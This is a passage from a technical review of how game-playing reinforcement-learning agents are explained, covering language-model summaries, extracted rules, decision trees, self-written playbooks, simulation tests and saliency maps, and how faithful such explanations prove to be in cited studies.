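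The researchers split the summaries into separate points and calculated recall and precision. Recall is the share of an expert's points that also appear in the model's summary, with half a mark for a partial match. Each expert then reviewed the model's points that they hadn't made and marked each as matched, partially matched or not matched. Precision is the share of the model's points that an expert had already made or accepted in this review, again with half marks. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the three experts.

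| Agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock, wide view | 0.50–0.92 | 0.86 |
| Unlock, short-sighted | 0.80–1.00 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 0.58–0.83 | 0.69–0.92 |
| Lava Gap | 0.67–0.93 | 0.77–0.85 |
| Red-Blue Doors | 0.86–0.90 | 0.77–0.87 |
| Crossing | 0.75–1.00 | 0.73–0.85 |
| Crafter, resource collector | 0.92–0.94 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Crafter, random | 0.78–1.00 | 0.86–0.96 |

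Mean recall was 0.840 and mean precision 0.839. For the six MiniGrid agents alone, they were 0.814 and 0.819. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the model rarely invented anything. Still, a precision of 0.839 means that the experts withheld 16% of the marks, which is equivalent to rejecting about one point in six or giving half credit to about one in three.

Recall is the more convincing of the two scores because the experts wrote their summaries before they saw the model's. For precision, they only had to decide whether a well-written claim fitted what they remembered of a video, and it is easier to accept such a claim than to think of it. But some of the agreement in recall may come from the instructions, which told the experts the agent's goal and gave them the same list of things to look for.

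The experts also differed among themselves. The summary of the wide-view Unlock agent covered half of one expert's points and 92% of another's. The researchers report that the experts gave the same mark 70% of the time, and that agreement was 0.72 by Gwet's AC1, a measure that corrects for chance. The experts agreed fairly well by either measure, but a chance-corrected figure can't normally be higher than the raw one, so the researchers may have counted near-agreements in only one of the two.

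### Why video can't confirm an agent's reasons

All three experts rejected one claim about the Crossing agent, which must get past walls to reach a green goal: "The agent frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles." MiniGrid has no action for checking, since the agent receives its view automatically at every step. The captions probably mentioned nearby walls often, and the model may have mistaken this for something the agent was doing.

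The experts could reject this claim because checking for walls would be an action, and they didn't see the agent do it. But many claims combine a visible action with a reason that no video can show. In Red-Blue Doors, the model wrote that the agent prioritises opening the red door before the blue one, "optimizing reward accumulation". An expert who accepts this sentence has confirmed only the order of the doors. That order doesn't show what the agent has learned to pursue, because the task requires every successful agent to follow it.

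A longer video of the same levels wouldn't help much, just as more clips of ordinary CoinRun levels couldn't show whether the agent was trying to reach the coin. Agreement among experts is therefore good evidence of what the agent did in the recordings, but weak evidence of why it did it.

Performance figures can't confirm a description either. *From Actions to Words* lists claims from the summaries beside each agent's results to show that the two are consistent. For Lava Gap, it pairs the claim "Jumps gap consistently" with a success rate of 100% and an average length of 10.82 steps. But these agents have only six actions: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up, drop and toggle. None of them is a jump, so the agent must walk through the gap. The success rate would be the same whether it jumped or walked.

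### Two agents with no strategy

Two of the nine agents choose every action at random, one in Unlock and one in Crafter. These two agents show whether the language model will invent a strategy where there is none. If it were relying on its knowledge of the game, it might write that the random Unlock agent looks for the key and takes it to the door.

GPT-4 Turbo passed this test in Unlock. It described the agent's behaviour as unstructured and noted that the agent toggled doors repeatedly and picked up and dropped keys without using them. But the test was fairly easy, because the records included the reward, which was almost always zero, and the prompt included a question about randomness. An agent that reliably succeeds but chooses at random between several equally good routes would be a harder test, because its rewards would look like those of an agent with a clear strategy.

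The result in Crafter was worse. The summaries of the random agent and the trained resource collector both include a point headed "Predictable Behavior". The random agent is predictable only in that it always does badly. It picks uniformly from Crafter's 17 actions, so even someone who knew exactly how it works could predict its next action only about 6% of the time. The model also reported that the agent very often chose to do nothing, although it should do so in about 6% of steps, as often as it chooses any other action.

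Yet the experts gave this summary the highest average precision of the eight. Most of its points concern poor results, such as failed crafting and falling health, which are easy to see on video. An attempt to craft a tool without the materials probably looks much the same as doing nothing. The summary also mentions a lack of "learning from past failures", which suggests an agent that tries to craft things and doesn't learn how, but this agent wasn't trying to do anything. The experts agreed most with a summary of an agent that had no strategy, so their scores can't be taken as a measure of how well a summary describes a strategy.

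### Why readers preferred text but did no better with it

For the second study, the researchers recruited 200 native English speakers online and kept the answers of 192. Each person watched two minutes of full episodes played by either the wide-view or the short-sighted Unlock agent. They then read the text summary and watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips of the same agent, in either order. They rated both on eight statements about qualities such as clarity and accuracy.

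Text scored higher on all eight statements. When asked which summary was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour, 75.5% of people chose text. The average rating was 5.97 in favour of text, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant no preference.

In a second task, people saw a summary and picked the agent it described from three 20-second videos. Half of the conditions used text summaries and half used clips. Everyone answered three questions, one each about the wide-view, random and short-sighted agents. Both groups did better than guessing, but their accuracy did not differ significantly on any question (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39), and the differences did not all favour the same kind of summary. For the short-sighted agent, people who read text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate.

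The results of the second task can't rule out a moderate difference between text and clips. Each group had only about a hundred people, and one of the three questions was always about the agent from the first task, for which everyone had already seen both kinds of summary. Still, text did reasonably well given that its readers had to imagine what the described behaviour would look like, while people with clips only had to match one video to another.

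People can like a summary better without learning more from it because identifying an agent and preferring a summary depend on different parts of the text. A reader can identify an agent from one accurate detail that sets it apart, such as picking up a key and dropping it again, even though the rest of the summary could be wrong. A preference depends on the whole text, including the reasons it gives. The study also tended to favour text over clips, since people had just watched two minutes of full episodes and the clips only showed them more footage of the same kind.

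Comments in the earlier version of *From Actions to Words* suggest that participants liked the summaries in large part because they gave reasons for the agent's behavior. One participant had noticed the agent turning unexpectedly and wrote, "The summary explains why." Another considered the text objective and their own interpretation of the clips subjective. But the text is also an interpretation, written by a language model that was given only captions, and the study had no way to check whether its reasons were right. One of the eight statements used to rate the summaries was about whether they gave insights that weren't immediately apparent from the video, and an invented reason could score as well on this as a real one.

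A third participant concluded from the text that the agent was following a maze strategy of always turning right at a wall. The model had called this the "right-wall method" in its summary of the short-sighted agent. Following a wall is a well-known way out of a maze, so the model had certainly seen it in its training text. Nobody gave the agent, a small neural network, such a rule, though it may have learned to behave as if it had one. Counting its left and right turns at walls would be an easy way to check.

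Admoni (2026) acknowledges in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that as explanations become more abstract and fluent, it becomes harder to assess whether they reflect what the agent actually does, and that a persuasive explanation may give people a false sense of understanding. Admoni has since begun measuring faithfulness directly, though so far for language models' explanations of their own decisions rather than for summaries of game-playing agents.

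### Finding a known strategy in a long record

Researchers can more easily tell whether a language model can recover a strategy from a record when they wrote the strategy themselves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote strategies for rock-paper-scissors players in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*. Some players chose each move with fixed odds, while others followed a rule that depended on earlier rounds, such as a fixed response to the opponent's last move. Two players may use rock, paper and scissors equally often even though one is random and the other is completely predictable from the previous round.

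Seven language models or versions of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, read records of 100 to 1,000 rounds and tried to identify both players' strategies. All seven were less accurate on average with rule-following players than with fixed-odds players, and the difference was significant for six. Between 100 and 1,000 rounds, accuracy fell for all seven models with fixed-odds players and for nearly all of them with rule-following players. Given the same list of possible strategies, a simple statistical method that picks the one that makes the record most probable was right every time, so the records contained enough information and the models failed to use it.

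These models are all newer than the one Admoni and colleagues used, and a SySLLM prompt for Unlock contains a similar number of steps. Rock-paper-scissors is an unusually abstract test, and a language model may more easily detect that an agent fetches a key before opening a door. But the result is a reason to doubt its claims about rules that depend on earlier events.

Wang and colleagues also had models continue the games in the style of the players the models had identified. In 41.8% of the 282 cases where a model had identified the wrong strategy, the frequencies of the moves it produced were still within 0.02 of the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A summary can likewise report correctly how often an agent turns left and still be wrong about what makes it turn. One solution is to let an ordinary program search for the rules and use the language model only to put them into words.

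### Summaries for chess players and teams of agents

In chess, researchers have given the language model the strategy instead of asking it to find one. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026), a program used the chess engine Stockfish to build a tree for each of 100 puzzles, with the engine's best move in every position and up to three of the opponent's strongest replies. A language model then described the tree in words. Each description covers only the next few moves of one puzzle, so it is much narrower than a summary of how an agent generally plays.

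Cui and colleagues did not rely on readers' ratings, because a description can sound plausible and still leave out an important move. They had a player use the description to solve the puzzle, and then had Stockfish evaluate the final position in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. The score is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · cp))

where cp is the player's advantage. An even position scores 0.5, and an advantage of one pawn scores about 0.59. The opponent didn't always play the engine's preferred reply. At each turn, the program tried up to three replies and continued with the one that the player handled worst, so a description that covered only the expected moves would do badly.

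Most of the players were language models, and they did better with a description than without one. They usually did even better with the tree in a structured data format. Cui and colleagues call putting the tree into words "beneficial but lossy". Descriptions based only on the names of chess concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", typically helped very little. In studies with people, the descriptions helped them too. Cui and colleagues warn against relying on language models instead of people to evaluate this kind of text.

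In LLAMIA, the system in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), a language model reads a chess network's internal state directly, without captions. It can explain the same state differently depending on the playing strength named in the instructions. Twelve players rated at least 1700 scored it higher than the alternative, by a wider margin on insight than on accuracy. The explanations may really have been more insightful, but the result resembles that of the SySLLM study, where readers particularly valued the parts of the text they were least able to check.

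Researchers can test readers' understanding more directly by asking questions with known answers. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) did this for teams of agents that divide up a set of tasks. Its summaries come from a program that uses no language model. The program draws a diagram of which tasks come before which, converts it into a list of ordering rules, and adds a table of which agent does what. Twenty people used both this summary and an existing method that draws a separate graph of each agent's behaviour. They did better on questions about the agents' coordination when they used the new summary, probably because the separate graphs required them to work out the coordination themselves.

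## Summaries that can be run in the agent's place

Readers fill the gaps in a summary with common sense, so a vague summary can seem better than it is. If a summary is precise enough to determine an action in every state, a program can play the game by following it, and researchers can compare the program's actions and score with the agent's. "The agent is careful near enemies" is too vague for this test, but a list of conditions with an action for each is precise enough.

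### Conditions for each action

Autonomous Policy Explanation, which Hayes and Shah introduced in 2017, produces conditions under which an agent takes a given action. A person asks when the agent takes the action, and the system collects the recorded states in which it did. The system describes these states with predicates and looks for a short formula that covers the resulting combinations. If an agent brakes when an obstacle is close and the road is wet, and also when an obstacle is close and the road is dry, the formula is "an obstacle is close".

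*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes several limits of this method. The computation needed to find the formula grows in proportion to 3ⁿ/n, where *n* is the number of predicates, so going from 8 predicates to 16 multiplies it by about 3,300. The system also works out each action's formula separately, so if the agent sometimes brakes and sometimes swerves when an obstacle is close, the answers to "When do you brake?" and "When do you swerve?" can be identical. And if every possible combination of predicate values occurs at least once with an action, that action's formula is always true and explains nothing.

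### From text to weighted rules

Terra and colleagues kept the questions and answers but replaced the search for a formula:

1. A language model translates the user's question into a database query, which fetches the relevant recorded states. The model has no other role.
2. For each feature of the state, the program trains a very small decision tree to predict the agent's action from that feature alone. The values at which the tree splits become the thresholds between levels such as "low", "medium" and "high".
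3. A clustering algorithm groups similar states. Within each group, the program keeps the most common combinations of levels until they cover a set share of the group, such as 70%, and drops the rest as outliers.
4. If a feature has the same level in all the combinations kept, it becomes part of the group's condition.
5. A template writes out the conditions, for example "speed is low AND height is high", and joins the groups with "OR". The researchers tried three language models for this step, but the models left out information and made mistakes.

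To test the text, the program turns it back into rules. Each pair of a condition *c* and an action *a* gets a weight, and the best of the four formulas the researchers tried was

w(c, a) = N(c, a) / N(c)

N(c) is the number of recorded states that meet condition c, and N(c, a) is the number of those in which the agent took action a. In a new state, the rules add up the weights of the conditions that hold and choose the action with the highest total. If no condition holds, they use the nearest condition.

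Suppose an obstacle is close in 100 of the recorded states, and the agent brakes in 80 of them and swerves in the other 20. The answers for braking and swerving both list this condition, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the rules always brake when an obstacle is close. This doesn't match what the agent did in the 20 states where it swerved, and a reader can't tell from the text what was different about those states.

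The rules also contain more than the text does. A reader who sees "speed is low" doesn't know where the threshold lies and can't look up the nearest condition. So even if the rules perform well, a person using the text might not do as well.

### Higher fidelity, worse play

Terra and colleagues tested both methods on three standard control games and an industrial simulation. In CartPole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land gently. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In the industrial simulation, the agent tilts the antennas of seven mobile-phone base stations to improve the signal. The table compares the methods' results, averaged over several settings, when every feature has two levels. The older method comes first in each pair.

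| Task | Number of conditions | Conditions shared by several actions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | none / 13.6 | – / 3.8 | – / 73.2% |
| LunarLander | 56.9 / 24.4 | 1.9 / 2.3 | 42.8% / 41.4% |
| MountainCar | none / 7.6 | – / 2.6 | – / 75.1% |
| Antenna tilt | 16.8 / 17.9 | 0.0 / 3.7 | 72.0% / 72.6% |

The older method produced no explanation for CartPole and MountainCar, because every combination of levels occurred. The new method always produced one, but in both tasks where the older method worked, the new one repeated more conditions across actions. Increasing the number of levels from two to seven reduced the average number of shared conditions from 2.9 to 0.3.

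When the rules replaced the agent, they failed in CartPole and LunarLander. In CartPole, they kept the pole up for only about 17% of the game's maximum time. Terra and colleagues explain that a few mistakes can decide the outcome and that the rules gave the wrong action in certain critical states. In MountainCar, the car reached the top in some episodes, and in the antenna simulation the rules performed nearly as well as the agent.

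Even where the rules worked, those that agreed with the agent most often were not always the best players:

| Task and rules | Fidelity | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, 2 levels | 87.9% | −69.7 |
| MountainCar, 5 levels | 91.6% | −68.8 |
| MountainCar, 6 levels | 90.5% | −81.7 |
| Antenna tilt, 2 levels, adjusted to share fewer conditions | 70.4% | 0.544 |
| Antenna tilt, older method | 72.0% | 0.527 |
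| Antenna tilt, 6 levels | 78.9% | 0.497 |
| Antenna tilt, 6 levels, adjusted for fidelity | 80.2% | 0.505 |

In MountainCar, −100 means failure. In the antenna task, the maximum is 1, and the agent itself earned 0.554. The differences in the antenna task are small, but the rules with the lowest fidelity earned the most.

In the first two rows, the rules' average recall over MountainCar's three actions rose from 62.7% with two levels to 91.6% with five, but the reward hardly changed. The lower figure is about what one would expect if the rules almost never chose one of the three actions. That action probably didn't matter much to the reward, but it would still belong in a description of how the agent drives.

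### Trees and logic programs

Decision trees have been used as runnable summaries for longer. A tree checks one feature at a time until it reaches an action. VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, runs the tree in the game, records the action the agent would have taken in each state the tree reached, and trains the tree on those actions. It gives more weight to critical states, where a wrong action would greatly reduce the agent's reward.

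A tree that a computer can run may still not help a reader understand the agent's strategy. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2025) compressed Atari screens into 16 unnamed features and fitted trees to them. In one Ms. Pac-Man example, the tree chooses action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. A reader could use this rule to predict the action without learning whether the agent was running from a ghost.

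Inductive logic programming starts from named predicates and searches for a short set of rules that fits the agent's recorded choices. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a car crossing an intersection, two robots delivering shelves in a warehouse, and a game in which two agents guard a landmark from a third. In plain English, one warehouse rule is "Turn right when carrying a requested shelf if there is a delivery point to the east."

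Veronese and colleagues considered the warehouse rules readable and apparently meaningful. But the rules' activation rate, the share of the robots' actions that the rules also recommended, only rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The rules were much better at predicting when a robot would load a shelf than how it would move. They point out that different movements can have the same result, since three left turns do the same as one right turn. The predicates also leave out which way the robot is facing. If "east" is a compass direction, the rule about turning right can be correct only for some headings.

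Activation rate is more lenient than fidelity, because the rules may recommend several actions at once. Rules that recommended every action in every state would score 100%. Having the rules play in the agents' place would have exposed this problem, but the researchers didn't do that. Although the two guards had the same goal, their rules differed from each other nearly as much as from the attacker's, probably because each guard had learned to cover a different landmark. The reward could not have shown this difference.

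*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) ran its rules in the agent's place. The method records the action a trained network rates highest in each of many states, builds an ordered list of rules from these records, and writes the list as a program in the logic language Prolog. The first rule whose condition holds decides the action. A small game in which the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal has only 16,944 reachable states, so Garrido-Merchán could calculate the expected reward exactly. Six rules were enough to reach the goal every time, and they earned slightly more reward than the fully trained networks they came from.

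Garrido-Merchán also stopped the training of some networks early. The rules from these networks did much worse, with a typical reward of 0.603. A further stage edited the rules and kept only the edits that increased the reward. This brought the rules to the best possible reward, 0.812, in 14 of 15 runs, but the edited rules agreed with the original network only about 71% of the time. Garrido-Merchán calls the result a repaired program rather than a faithful clone. The edited rules are a good replacement for the agent, but their reward alone wouldn't show how poorly they describe it.

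### What 95% agreement can hide

Suppose a CoinRun agent crosses a level in 100 actions, 95 steps to the right and five jumps over enemies. The rule "Always move right" matches 95 of them, but a character following it dies at the first enemy and scores nothing. Under a second set of rules, the character jumps over every enemy but also makes five unnecessary jumps on open ground. These rules also match the agent's actions 95% of the time, and the character scores the full 10 points.

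An identity that Garrido-Merchán uses shows how much each disagreement costs:

J(agent) − J(rules) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (Q(sₜ, agent's action) − Q(sₜ, rules' action))]

J is the expected total reward, and the sum is over the states the agent visits. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Q is the expected reward from taking an action and then following the *rules*. The term is zero wherever the rules and the agent choose the same action, so the loss depends on how much each disagreement reduces the expected reward and how often the agent visits the states where they disagree.

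Ignoring the discount, the formula assigns the whole 10-point loss from the rule "Always move right" to the last enemy. A correct jump at any earlier enemy gains nothing, because the rule would still walk the character into the next one. The formula gives the correct total loss, but it can't be used to rank the five enemies by importance.

Fidelity alone is a poor guide to the loss. In the game with the key and the door, the rules from fully trained networks disagreed with the network's preferred action 5% of the time. At that rate, the standard worst-case bound allows a loss of about 990 points, in a game where the best possible total is 0.81. The rules actually scored 0.073 higher than the networks.

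Researchers usually measure fidelity in states that the agent visited, but when the rules play, a small error can take them to states the agent never reaches, where further errors follow. Garrido-Merchán's rules for LunarLander agreed with the network more often as they became more detailed, yet they crashed at every level of detail, with average scores between −467 and −240. When the rules were also trained on the network's choices in states the *rules* had reached, as in VIPER, the score rose to 155, compared with 221 for the network. In CartPole, where the rules of Terra and colleagues had failed, about 34 rules trained this way scored 473, compared with 490 for the network. So rules can play CartPole well, but a record of good play contains few examples of recovering from mistakes.

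One partial remedy is to report fidelity in critical states separately. In the CoinRun example, this fidelity would be 0% for "Always move right" and 100% for the rules with pointless jumps. Training with extra weight on critical states may help less. In CartPole, Garrido-Merchán trained VIPER trees and ordinary trees on states the trees themselves had reached, and the two kinds scored within about two points of each other.

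### Matching moves without matching reasons

Even perfect fidelity wouldn't reveal the agent's reasons. On ordinary CoinRun levels, rules for reaching the coin and rules for just running right would both match the agent's actions 100% of the time and earn the full reward, so researchers would again have to move the coin to tell which rules describe the agent.

Garrido-Merchán's experiments in Door-Key show how much such a change can reveal. All the rules and trees came from networks trained on an 8 × 8 grid. Some trees used the absolute coordinates of the agent and objects, while the other trees and the Prolog rules used relations such as "facing the key". On 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids, the networks still played well, as did the rules and trees based on relations, but the trees that used coordinates earned exactly zero. The networks were therefore not responding to row and column numbers.

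On the original grid, the Prolog rules agreed with the network in about 91% of states, compared with about 99% for the trees based on relations, but both did equally well on the other grids.

The Prolog rules read like a sensible strategy in which the agent goes to the goal if there is a way through, picks up the key when facing it, and otherwise heads for the key or the door. But the predicate for "heads for" searches for the shortest path each time, and that search is part of the vocabulary Garrido-Merchán supplied. The network may have learned something equivalent, or it may have a large collection of local habits that usually produce short paths. The rules therefore don't show whether the agent plans its route.

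### Agents that write their own playbook

If an agent already worked from a written strategy, there might be no need to extract one. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) describes such an agent, CEL, built from a language model with 4 billion parameters. CEL starts with a list of possible actions but no rules of the game. Between games, it reviews its play and updates two texts, a rulebook on how the game works and a playbook of strategic advice. During a game, it uses these texts to judge its position, predicts the result of each possible action, and picks the action with the best predicted result.

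CEL won 54% of games in a small version of Minesweeper, 84% in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and 97% in Frozen Lake, where the player has to cross a grid without falling into a hole. In Minesweeper, the same language model without this training won only 26% of games, even when the researchers gave it the correct rules.

The agent's improvement can't be attributed to the texts alone, because the researchers also trained the model's weights on wins and losses. In Minesweeper tests, the agent barely improved without a rulebook. With a rulebook that was never updated, it improved at first and then got worse. In another test, the researchers moved an agent trained on Frozen Lake to Minesweeper and froze its weights. It still improved as it revised its texts, and it won 46.9% of games. Since the weights didn't change, the improvement probably came from the texts. But the rulebook and playbook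 changed together, so the test doesn't show whether the agent was following any particular piece of strategic advice.

Examples in the paper suggest that CEL doesn't always follow its texts literally. CEL wrote in a Minesweeper rulebook that a winning board has no covered cells left, which is wrong because the mines stay covered. Yet in a sample of its reasoning, it correctly counts a board with three covered mines as a win. The two examples may come from different stages of training. The model's earlier training data also surely covered Minesweeper, so it could have learned the correct rule there, regardless of its rulebook.

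*DYSTIL* (Wang, McKeown and Ying, 2025) divides the work between two language models. GPT-4o writes a list of strategies from five expert demonstrations. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, has the list in its prompt at every step and learns to play, first by imitating the expert and then by reinforcement learning. From time to time, GPT-4o is given the steps that seem to have lost the most reward and proposes a revised list. The program then trains one copy of the smaller model with each list and keeps the copy that scores higher.

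The results vary a lot between the four grid worlds in which the researchers tested the method:

| Task | DYSTIL | Same player without strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moving obstacles | 65% | 16% |
| Unlocking a door and picking up an object | 10% | 6% |
| Finding a key in a row of rooms | 56% | 37% |
| Placing one object next to another | 32% | 17% |
| Average | 40.75% | 19% |

The best competing method averaged 23%. DYSTIL's average success rate fell by 7.75 percentage points when the researchers kept the first list throughout, so the revisions appear to help. But a higher score doesn't show that the player follows the new list. For instance, a list could help by drawing the player's attention to the right objects, even if the player ignored half of its advice.

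### Whether editing the text changes the play

If a written strategy guides an agent, changing the strategy should change the agent's play predictably. The main experiments on CEL and DYSTIL remove a text or stop updating it, but they don't reverse a single piece of advice to see how play changes.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, came closer to this with agents that store past experience as text. They studied four such systems with 13 language models, mostly on tasks other than games, such as using websites, answering questions and doing household chores in a simulated home. The systems store full records of earlier attempts and short lessons drawn from them. Shuffling the steps in the records, or replacing the records with ones from unrelated tasks, usually hurt performance. Corrupting the lessons, or replacing them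 with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols, usually made little difference.

One of the systems stores only lessons, so full records couldn't have distracted its agent. Removing the lessons lowered its success rate on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with nonsense barely lowered it. Having some text there seems to have helped more than its content. Zhao and colleagues suggest that many lessons are too vague to guide a decision, that models pay more attention to the immediate situation, and that models already know enough for some tasks. Larger models performed better but were no more sensitive to the lessons.

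A playbook is much more like these lessons than like a full record, so the results are a reason to doubt that a playbook explains an agent's play. They don't settle the question for CEL or DYSTIL, which might have learned in training to use their texts. Zhao and colleagues also mainly compared success rates, which can stay the same even if an agent's actions change.

A better test would change one piece of advice and look at the moves it should affect. For example, one piece of advice in CEL's Minesweeper playbook is to avoid opening edge or corner cells early, because they have fewer neighbours and so give less information. If the agent follows this advice, reversing it should lead to more early moves at the edges and corners, without affecting its choice when the numbers already show that a cell is safe. For DYSTIL, researchers would need to repeat such a test at several stages of training,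 because the player is meant to absorb the strategies into its weights. The better it absorbs them, the less an edit to the list may change its play, even if the original list described that play well.

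## Tests of whether a description predicts the agent

In a simulation test, a person or a language model uses a description of the agent's strategy to predict its next move in new states. Researchers then run the agent in those states and count the correct predictions. The test works even for a description too loose for a program to play by, such as "The agent clears rubble as soon as it finds it." Because the count depends on what the agent does, a description can't score well just by sounding convincing.

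### Predicting with and without the description

To allow for what the predictor already knows about the game, a good simulation test has two phases. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets them out for language models that answer questions. Applied to a game, they are

first prediction = P(s, a, s′)

second prediction = P(s, a, e, s′)

In a two-phase test, a predictor sees the agent's action in one state and predicts its action in a new state, first without an explanation and then with one. Nothing else changes between the phases. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a test of this kind with people as well as language models. People may also improve because they are thinking about the question a second time, so it is safer to compare several kinds of explanation.

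An improvement of ten percentage points means more if the predictor was already right 85% of the time than if it was right 20% of the time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

The gain from an explanation is the increase in the share of correct predictions, divided by the largest increase possible. If an explanation raises the share from 60% to 70%, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 40, or 0.25. A negative gain means that the explanation misled the predictor. The researchers tested 18 language models that explained their own answers and found gains of 0.11 to 0.37. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, so the average gain can be positive even when a fair number of explanations are harmful.

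The new states can come from ordinary play or from state editing, where researchers change one feature of a state and run the agent from there. Edited states can distinguish between descriptions that ordinary play can't, such as "it seeks the coin" and "it runs right" in CoinRun, but a badly chosen edit may test something the description doesn't cover. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* repeats an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. This explanation doesn't help predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that depends on the weight it assigns to a dollar bill.

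The researchers avoided odd inputs by using real records that differed from the original in at most two features. For a game, this would mean picking slightly different states from recorded play. That keeps the states realistic but leaves out any situation that never came up in the recordings.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists some drawbacks of only asking people to predict the agent's next action. The action may be easy to guess, and it reveals little about an agent that takes thousands of actions to reach its goal. The explanation also can't mention the action, since that would give away the answer. An alternative is to ask people which change to the state would make the agent act differently.

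### Checking the stories people tell about saliency maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), an early study, showed that explanations of game-playing agents needed such tests. It examined how researchers interpreted saliency maps of agents' screens and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence. Some claims were also impossible to test. One stated that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that it hadn't.

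Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations of their own by editing the game's state. They used a version of the Atari games that let them move objects directly, so the game drew a normal screen for each edited state.

The first explanation was about Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and a popular explanation is that they learn to aim at it. In one recorded frame, the saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which seemed to support this. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. But the brightness faded as the tunnel moved left and increased as the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The researchers measured the saliency map rather than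 where the agent sent the ball, so the test doesn't rule out that the agent sometimes aims at tunnels, but it does show that a bright tunnel in one frame is poor evidence of such aiming.

The other two were about Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man:

- The score display was often as bright on the map as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Changing the displayed score made the agent play worse, by an amount that depended on the change. The map looked much the same each time, so it gave no hint of how differently the agent was playing.
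- Enemies close to the player seemed to be brighter, as if the agent were watching for them. In 1,000 frames, the researchers found no substantial correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness, and moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but can't explain it. They recommended stating each idea in three parts: what is salient, what the agent has therefore learned, and what it does as a result. They also warned about "fat-hand" edits, which change more than the researcher intended. For example, moving the player to the other side of the maze changes its distance from every enemy as well as its position.

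Towers and colleagues later found that people draw wrong conclusions from saliency maps too. In their Ms. Pac-Man study, people who saw saliency maps named the agent's goal correctly 22.5% of the time, slightly less often than if they had guessed. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. Most of these people thought an agent trained to lose lives as fast as possible had some other goal, usually eating dots.

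### Searching or rescuing

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested written explanations on language models and people. Their main setting was a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The researchers wrote the agents' rules, so they knew the right explanations. A "Rescue" agent deals with rubble and victims as it finds them, while a "Search" agent explores every room first.

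One method fits a decision tree to the agent's recorded actions. For a given state, it asks a language model to explain the path through the tree, which is the list of conditions that lead to the agent's action. A Search agent's path consists mostly of checks for unexplored rooms, even when rubble is in view, so the language model can infer that the agent is exploring.

The researchers compared this with giving the language model samples of the agent's states and actions, or nothing about the agent's behaviour. GPT-4 wrote an explanation and then predicted the agent's next action. The table shows how often its predictions were right, with 20 states in each cell. In an ambiguous state, both strategies call for the same action now but different actions on the next step.

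| Agent and situation | Decision path | Recorded moves | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, goal more than one step away | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Rescue, goal reached on this step | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Search, goal more than one step away | 95% | 60% | 65% |
| Search, goal reached on this step | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 5% | 30% |

The ambiguous states are the most informative. GPT-4 tended to assume that any agent on a rescue mission would clear rubble and help victims at once. This assumption gave good predictions for the Rescue agent, so a test on that agent alone would have made all three methods look about equally good. For the Search agent, only the decision path corrected the assumption. The path's one bad result, 40%, came from states where the agent was about to reach its goal. The path explains only the current action,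 so it contains little about what the agent will do next.

GPT-4 made its predictions in a follow-up to the prompt for the explanation, so it may have used the decision path as well as the explanation. The study with people better isolates the effect of the explanation. Twenty-nine participants watched part of a mission and predicted the agent's next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4.0 times as high with the decision-path explanations as with no explanation, and 14.2 times as high as with the explanations based on recorded moves. If these ratios are comparable, the explanations based on recorded moves made predictions less accurate than no explanation did. For example, if people were right half the time unaided, they would be right 80% of the time with the decision-path explanations and only about 22% of the time with those based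 on recorded moves.

Yet people showed no significant preference between these two kinds of explanation. In interviews, some said that an explanation based on recorded moves didn't fit the agent's strategy, but they liked it at least as much because it could have been true of another agent. The decision path put into text by a template, without a language model, was also much less helpful than the written explanation (the odds differed by a factor of 18), although it contained the same conditions. People therefore need an accurate account of the agent in a form they can follow.

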